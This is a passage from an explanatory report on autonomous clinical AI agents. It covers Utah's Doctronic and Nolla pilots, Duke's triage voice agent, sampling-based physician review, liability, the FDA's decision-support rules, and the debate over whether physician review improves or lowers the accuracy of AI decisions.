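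The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal using the information the agent had gathered. Their agreement shows that the agent reasons much as they do from the same facts, but it doesn't show that those facts were complete. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah told the medical board that reviewers agree with the agent as often as they agree with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks.

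Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. This could spare some patients an unnecessary delay, but the system may also approve more requests that it shouldn't. Physicians would therefore have to check the new version before using the earlier results to justify less review.

About three months into the pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the state Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

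Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase. The state and the medical board had set up a joint working group by then.

Utah has also approved similar projects, including three that could eventually provide drugs or care plans without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). One, from Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's by letting an AI issue first prescriptions, though only for topical acne treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician will approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, a physician will review the prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them. After that, a physician will review only a weekly sample.

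### A voice agent on a nurses' phone line

Cancer patients call a triage line when they have a problem between visits, and a nurse decides how urgent it is. Many also call about appointments or paperwork. Duke's voice agent answers the calls, collects information and filters out requests that are not clinical (Yesil, 2026, *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*). Calls about symptoms presumably still go to a nurse.

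Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the agent cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds in a pilot. Duke is now introducing the agent at all eight of its locations.

That figure measures where calls went first, so it may overstate how much the nurses' workload fell. If 60 of every 100 calls used to go straight to a nurse, about 20 would do so now. Some of the other 40 might still reach a nurse after the agent had taken down the details. This could save time on each of those calls, but a nurse would still have to handle them.

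It also doesn't measure safety. Suppose a patient on chemotherapy calls to move an appointment and mentions that she has felt hot since last night. A fever can be an emergency for her because chemotherapy weakens the immune system. If the agent treats the call as a scheduling request, no nurse will have a chance to correct the mistake. To find out how often this happens, Duke would have to check a sample of the calls that never reached a nurse and follow up with the patients.

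### Review before release and review by sample

The designs give clinicians different chances to catch an error:

| Design | What the clinician sees | When | As the number of patients grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | Full conversation, note and draft message | Before the patient gets advice | Every patient adds review time |
| Doctronic, first phase | Information the agent collected | Before the pharmacy gets the prescription | Every renewal adds review time |
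| Doctronic, third phase | A random sample, plus cases the agent passes on | After release for the sample | More renewals that nobody checks |
| Duke | Calls the agent passes on | After the agent has sorted them | More calls that no nurse hears |

Suppose an agent renews 10,000 prescriptions a month, and 200 of the renewals are mistakes. If physicians check every renewal before release, they have a chance to stop all 200. If they check a random 10%, as Fierce Healthcare says Doctronic plans for its second phase, they would see about 20 of the mistakes. The other 180 would reach patients without any review, and the 20 might reach patients before review, because physicians check the sample only after release.

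A sample is much better at measuring how often the agent errs. Finding 20 mistakes in 1,000 renewals would put the error rate between about 1.3% and 3.1%, which is precise enough to show whether the agent is getting much worse. But a sample would probably miss rare dangers. If two of the 10,000 renewals could kill a patient, the sample would have only about a 19% chance of including at least one of them.

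If physicians spent two minutes checking each of 10,000 renewals a month, the work would take more than 330 hours, roughly the working time of two physicians. They would spend most of that time approving decisions that were already right, and a tired or hurried reviewer may start approving wrong ones too. The physicians who reviewed AMIE's cases often made poor edits even though they could read the whole conversation.

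A hospital could check every renewal of a risky drug, such as a blood thinner, and only a random sample of the others. It could also have physicians check the cases in which the agent is uncertain, as in the deferral rule of Zhang and colleagues. Checking risky drugs and uncertain cases would still miss a confident mistake about a drug that everyone considered safe, so the hospital would still need the random sample.

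The number of patients in the first phase also limits what a state can learn before it relaxes the review. If physicians found no dangerous errors in the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If they found none in Nolla's first 100 patients, it could be as high as 3%. Such a rate may be acceptable for acne creams but would be far too high for blood thinners.

### Who answers for a wrong decision

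In American malpractice cases, a patient generally has to show that a clinician didn't provide the care a reasonably careful clinician would have in the same situation, and that this caused harm. The court would therefore look at whether the decision to follow or override an AI's advice was reasonable given what the clinician knew or should have found out, and neither choice would by itself establish whether the clinician was negligent.

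Suppose the man with the clot tells an agent that he has surgery next week, the agent recommends renewing his apixaban without comment, and the physician approves it. If he then bleeds during the operation, she would have trouble blaming the agent, because the surgery was in the information she reviewed. If the agent had flagged the surgery and she had overridden the warning, it could become evidence against her. Doctronic's plan calls for the system to log every decision, so the patient's lawyer could probably find the warning.

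The physician's legal position would be better if the patient had never mentioned the surgery and she had no reason to suspect it. His lawyer might then argue that she or the company should have obtained his health record first. A clinician who rejects an agent's good advice faces the same test, and she is safer if she can point to a fact about the patient that justified her decision than if she has only her distrust of AI to point to.

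When physicians review only a sample of an agent's decisions, there may be no clinician who made a given decision. Utah's agreement makes Doctronic fully responsible for running and monitoring its system, and patients can still sue the company. Doctronic also agreed to protect the state offices involved from any claims.

However, Doctronic said in its public terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". It also denied that the service creates a doctor–patient relationship and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its May memorandum, the policy office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot. It reasoned that the company was in effect exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes a physician to malpractice claims. The state has since listed clearer liability terms among the pilot's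 improvements.

### The FDA's test of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a medical device, but Congress exempted tools that support clinicians' decisions and meet four conditions. The tool must not analyze medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline, and it must support or advise a health professional. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), it must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations rather than rely primarily on them. Software that fails any of these conditions is still legal, but the FDA may regulate it as a device.

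The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in nonbinding guidance. The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from January 29 and replaced one from January 6. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA now considers time pressure when judging whether clinicians can independently review a recommendation, because a clinician who must act at once may be unable to check the reasons for it. The National Law Review reports that the agency will also consider how automated the software is. The FDA has not explained exactly which decisions count as time-critical.

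The guidance covers only tools for health professionals. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that it also doesn't specifically mention AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote AI innovation. The guidance is therefore poorly suited to agents that talk to patients.

AMIE's review screen comes closest of the three designs to meeting the test, because the physician can compare the plan with the full conversation and has no fixed deadline. The guidance does not address the interview with the patient. Duke's agent may not need the exemption if it only sorts administrative calls, since the law does not treat administrative software as a medical device. Its status would be less clear if it also judged how urgent a symptom was.

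The test is whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation, which doesn't guarantee that they will review it well. A physician with two minutes for each renewal might be able to see all the patient's answers and still rely on the agent. Time pressure can therefore come from the number of cases as well as from a medical emergency.

In the third phase of the Utah pilot, the agent would issue most renewals before any clinician could review them. Those renewals are unlikely to qualify for an exemption that depends on a professional's independent review. A separate question is whether the agent is a medical device at all. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised that question about Nolla's system in an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology, and pointed out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. The question may have little practical effect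 in Utah for now, because Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene in the program.

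## The dispute over keeping a physician in the loop

Hospitals and regulators usually treat a physician's review as a safeguard. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, argues that this review may soon make care worse. The essay is by Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there; the investor Vinod Khosla; and Khosla's son Neal.

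Both Khoslas have money at stake. Neal is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod has invested in Curai, OpenAI and other AI ventures, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Most of the evidence they cite comes from other researchers, although some of it comes from Google's and Microsoft's tests of their own systems.

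### The argument of the essay

In their essay, Emanuel and his co-authors argue that AI already matches or beats physicians at five tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They also argue that once AI is consistently better at a task, a physician who corrects it will probably lower its accuracy. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Surgery and other physical procedures would also still need people.

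Opponents of keeping a physician in the loop have plenty of evidence that AI can outperform physicians who work without it. In 159 simulated consultations, Google's AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, compared with 37% for primary care physicians. OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. In a randomized trial, diabetes patients who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

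None of these comparisons included physicians who had the same AI, so they can't show whether a physician would have made its results worse. For that, the essay relies on the 2024 trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians using it, and on reviews of experiments with people and AI working together. (In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who worked with the model in a more structured way scored about as well as the model alone.)

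Physicians might get in the way for two reasons. One is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms that is reportedly strongest among highly trained experts. The other is deskilling, the loss of skills that physicians stop practicing when they rely on AI. Chess may offer a precedent for leaving the human out, since by 2017 computers playing alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers. But a chess program has complete information about the board, whereas a medical AI may lack facts that the physician knows.

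### What the 106 experiments measured

The main source for the claim about teams is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. To compare different tasks, the researchers divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. For example, if the standard deviation is 10 points, an effect of −0.54 means that the team scored about five points lower.

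| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Team compared with AI, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| Team compared with people, where people were better alone | +0.46 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but when the AI alone was better than people alone, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's own. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In a bird identification task with the same setup, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%.

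As these examples suggest, many of the experiments were not medical. According to Medical Economics, at least 20 of the 106 were. Most tested older kinds of AI, not LLMs. This sits awkwardly with how the essay's authors treat other evidence. As epocrates points out, they dismiss an 83-study meta-analysis that found no clear advantage for AI because 80 of its studies used older versions of ChatGPT. (That analysis found AI about as accurate as non-specialist physicians but less accurate than specialists, according to Osaka Metropolitan University's *Large-Scale Meta-Analysis Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Generative AI and Physicians*.)

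Older studies are a poor guide to how good AI is now, but it is still reasonable to cite them because people's habits in handling advice may change more slowly than the models do. Newer reviews also report similar results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (−0.35), though the second figure comes from only 54 experiments. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that teams rarely achieve full complementarity.

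These averages don't establish a rule that a weaker partner must drag down a stronger one. Among the decision tasks in the 2024 analysis that measured accuracy, the team beat both people and AI in 140 of 315 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's advice and made the final decision, so the analysis mostly tested that one arrangement. Two experiments that divided the work differently had better results, even though the AI was the stronger partner in both:

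| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing physical therapy patients | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| Classifying images | 67% | 75% | 84% |

In the first, therapists gave the AI feedback on features of the patient, and the AI made the final assessment. In the second, the AI estimated whether it or the person was more likely to be right about each image, and passed on the images where the person had the better chance. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was also associated with better results, but the researchers caution that other features of those experiments may explain this.

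### The study of 76 emergency patients

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), another study often cited in this debate, used real patients' records. The researchers randomly selected cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and divided each into three stages: triage, the first physician's evaluation, and admission to the hospital. OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians listed possible diagnoses at each stage. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and in more than 80% of cases said they couldn't tell whether the writer was a person or an AI.

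The journal *Science* published the final version, which covered 76 patients, in April 2026. At triage, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, compared with 50–55% for the physicians, according to Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency triage diagnosis trial*. The difference amounts to about 9 to 13 patients. When more information was available, o1 reached 82% and the physicians 70–79%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

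This is better evidence than a tidy exam case because the records were unedited. But the study compared o1 with only two physicians, and they all worked from text, so none of them could see how distressed or pale a patient looked. Brodeur and colleagues also point out that emergency decisions are often about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, rather than the exact diagnosis.

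The emergency study did not test physicians who had o1's advice. In one case, a patient with a blood clot in the lungs was getting worse, and the physicians thought the blood thinners were failing. The AI identified a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, and correctly suggested that the lupus was inflaming the lungs. A physician who read that suggestion might have acted on it, so the case supports using AI as a second opinion as much as using it alone.

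Another result from the study suggests a reason for the essay's prediction that the gap will grow. On the five treatment cases from the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 42% and physicians using it had 41%. A preview version of o1 scored 86%, more than double either result. The researchers did not test whether physicians with access to the newer model could have matched its score.

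### When review raises accuracy

Whether review helps depends on how often physicians change right answers as well as how often they fix wrong ones. Let *p* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *a* the share of its right answers that physicians override, *b* the share of its wrong answers that they override, and *c* the share of those wrong answers that they replace with the right one. If overriding a right answer always produces a wrong one, then:

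Team accuracy = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*bc*

Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases. Physicians override 5% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and find the right answer in 70% of the wrong ones they override. For 1,000 patients, the results are:

| AI's answer | Patients | Overridden | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Wrong | 100 | 30 | 21 |
| Total | 1,000 | 75 | 876 |

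Accuracy falls from 90% to 87.6% when physicians can override the AI's answers. Their judgment is useful, since they are six times as likely to override a given wrong answer as a given right one. But the AI gives nine times as many right answers as wrong ones, so the physicians override more right answers than wrong ones. They also don't always replace a wrong answer with the correct one.

Review breaks even when physicians fix as many wrong answers as they lose right ones, or when *a* = *bc*(1 − *p*)/*p*. Here that means overriding about 2.3% of the right answers. If physicians still overrode 5% of them, they would have to fix 45% of the wrong answers to break even. At the same 70% success rate, they would have to override about 64% of the wrong answers instead of 30%.

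The more accurate the AI, the fewer of its right answers physicians can afford to override:

| AI accuracy | Break-even override rate if physicians fix 21% of errors | If they fix 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9.0% | 25.7% |
| 80% | 5.3% | 15.0% |
| 90% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 95% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Emanuel makes the same point in Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), using an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. It would make one mistake in 1,000 cases, so even a physician who always fixed that mistake would do worse than the AI alone if they wrongly overrode it in more than one of the other 999. The arithmetic is correct, but physicians might override an AI less as it improves, and few of the clinical results described so far come close to 99.9%.

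To settle whether review helps in practice, a trial would have to measure all three rates, *a*, *b* and *c*, with the AI's own mistakes rather than planted ones.

### Reviewing some cases and weighing the harm

A hospital can make physician review more likely to help by choosing which cases physicians review. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the agent was right in 230 of the 279 cases it deferred and in 269 of the 272 it kept. If physicians fixed 21% of the errors in either group, review would do more harm than good once they overrode more than about 4.5% of the right answers in the deferred group, or 0.2% in the kept group. Sending every case to a physician would therefore lose most of the benefit of knowing where the agent was uncertain.

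Counting all errors equally can also give the wrong answer about whether review helps patients. In the example with 1,000 patients, physicians create 45 errors and fix 21. Review still helps patients, even though accuracy falls, if the errors physicians fix would have done more than about 2.1 times as much harm, on average, as the ones they create. If the fixed errors are three times as harmful, the break-even override rate rises from 2.3% to 7%.

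For example, a physician might stop an agent from sending home the 58-year-old man with a lung clot, and when she wrongly overrides the agent, she might mostly mistake one minor infection for another. But she could instead dismiss a correct warning about the clot and fix trivial errors elsewhere, in which case review would be even worse than the accuracy figures suggest. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that keeping people involved in high-stakes work may be worthwhile if it reduces rare but very serious errors.

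The AMIE study provides a hint of this, where reviewers made the diagnoses worse on balance but often recommended more urgent or more specialized care. A score based only on the diagnosis would miss both the benefit if that advice prevented a death and the drawback if the extra care was unnecessary.

### Who gathers the facts

The essay criticizes a book on AI in healthcare by Robert Wachter, a physician who expects AI-aided physicians to provide the best care and AI alone to become medicine's "economy class". He nevertheless agrees with much of the essay. He accepts that when AI is given a curated set of facts, it will often beat physicians at diagnosis and treatment decisions, and physicians may sometimes get in the way. But he objects that patients usually don't know which facts matter, so someone has to draw out the relevant ones.

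He points to an Oxford experiment in which an AI did much worse when lay people described a medical case to it than when it received the written case. Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in a response that Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They argue that the participants were describing someone else's illness, and that someone who really had the worst headache of their life would not call it just a "bad headache". They also cite AMIE's better results at taking histories. For instance, physicians gave AMIE favorable ratings for drawing out patients' complaints in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for physicians. But AMIE's patients were actors, so they were also describing illnesses they did not have.

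Their best evidence is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real patient visits. The AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the patient and could read the AI's recommendations, yet the physicians' recommendations were rated worse than the AI's. Because the AI questioned the patients itself, this result challenges the idea that AI outperforms physicians only when someone else has gathered the facts. The study doesn't show what happened to the patients, though, and the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations.

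When an AI is right 90% of the time, a reason for overriding it should be trusted only if it is at least nine times as likely to lead a physician to correct the AI when it is wrong as to reject its answer when it is right. A fact the AI lacked, such as the man's upcoming surgery when it renews his blood thinner, could easily meet that standard, but a vague feeling that the AI is wrong rarely will. Physicians may therefore help more by finding missing facts and giving them to the AI, as the physical therapists did, than by arguing with its reasoning.

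Physicians and AI can also help each other because they make different mistakes. A study led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development used written cases and found that combining a clinician's diagnoses with an LLM's was more accurate than using either alone, according to UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* also describes the study. The result is evidence against the idea that AI alone must be best, but pooling two sets of answers is different from letting a physician overrule the AI.

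### Better decisions and better health

The physician Sumant Ranji bases his criticism on the history of hospital quality improvement. Hospitals have often measured processes, such as whether staff followed a guideline, because these are easier to measure than patients' health, but some of those measures turned out to have little connection with better outcomes. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji warns that studies of AI may repeat the mistake by scoring diagnoses and test choices, often for simulated patients. Southwick reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol made a similar objection, commenting that the essay's claim "remains unproven" because the studies did not take place in real-world medicine.

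Ranji cites the trial in Kenya, where records improved without a clear reduction in treatment failures. The trial supports his general point but is weak evidence against autonomous AI, because it tested clinicians with AI, not AI alone, and the clinicians often ignored good advice. Emanuel could use the same result to argue that the clinicians were the obstacle.

Both sides need evidence from patient outcomes, including those who say physician review protects patients. Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing in real care but says the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment is holding that testing back. Some useful studies could go ahead without those rules. Researchers could run an agent silently alongside physicians, as the HemaGuide team did, and follow the patients to assess whose recommendations would have served them better. This wouldn't prove what would have happened under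 the agent's plan, but it could identify the disagreements most worth testing in a trial.

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) takes a position between the two sides. It accepts that the results of recent studies conflict with what some call the fundamental theorem of informatics, which holds that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone. But many participants in those studies had never used advanced generative AI, so the results may reflect inexperience more than they reflect physicians in general. The article calls for studies in live clinics and new thinking about what only human professionals can provide.

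### Responsibility and the rest of a physician's work

Wachter also compares physicians to doormen. A hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door may discover only later that he also recognized guests and watched the street. A health system might likewise notice what physicians contributed beyond diagnosis and treatment only after removing them. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas physicians misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. That figure shows how much room there is for improvement, but not how many of those errors an AI would avoid or how many new ones it would make.

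The American Medical Association takes a position closer to Wachter's. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practicing medicine. A framework the association released that week gives physicians the job of weighing risks against each patient's circumstances and goals. The essay's evidence is limited in this respect, since an AI can identify a cancer correctly without knowing whether the patient would accept a risky operation. But the association's position is also compatible with much of the essay, because a physician could discuss the options with the patient without the power to change the AI's diagnosis.

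Someone also has to answer for the AI's mistakes. Adam Rodman, one of the leaders of the *Science* study, told *The Guardian* that no formal framework for this exists yet. Most clinicians want to keep final authority, but a state could make the company liable instead, as Utah tried to do with Doctronic. A physician who approves thousands of decisions with no time to check them would give patients someone to blame but would not make care much safer. Emanuel lists liability among the problems to solve before wide use, and concedes that people forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine.

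He also accepts that hospitals will need physicians who can work without AI when a cyberattack or power failure takes the computers offline. If autonomous AI handled most routine cases, hospitals would have to keep those physicians in practice by reserving some cases for them, even if the AI was more accurate, or by training them regularly in simulations.
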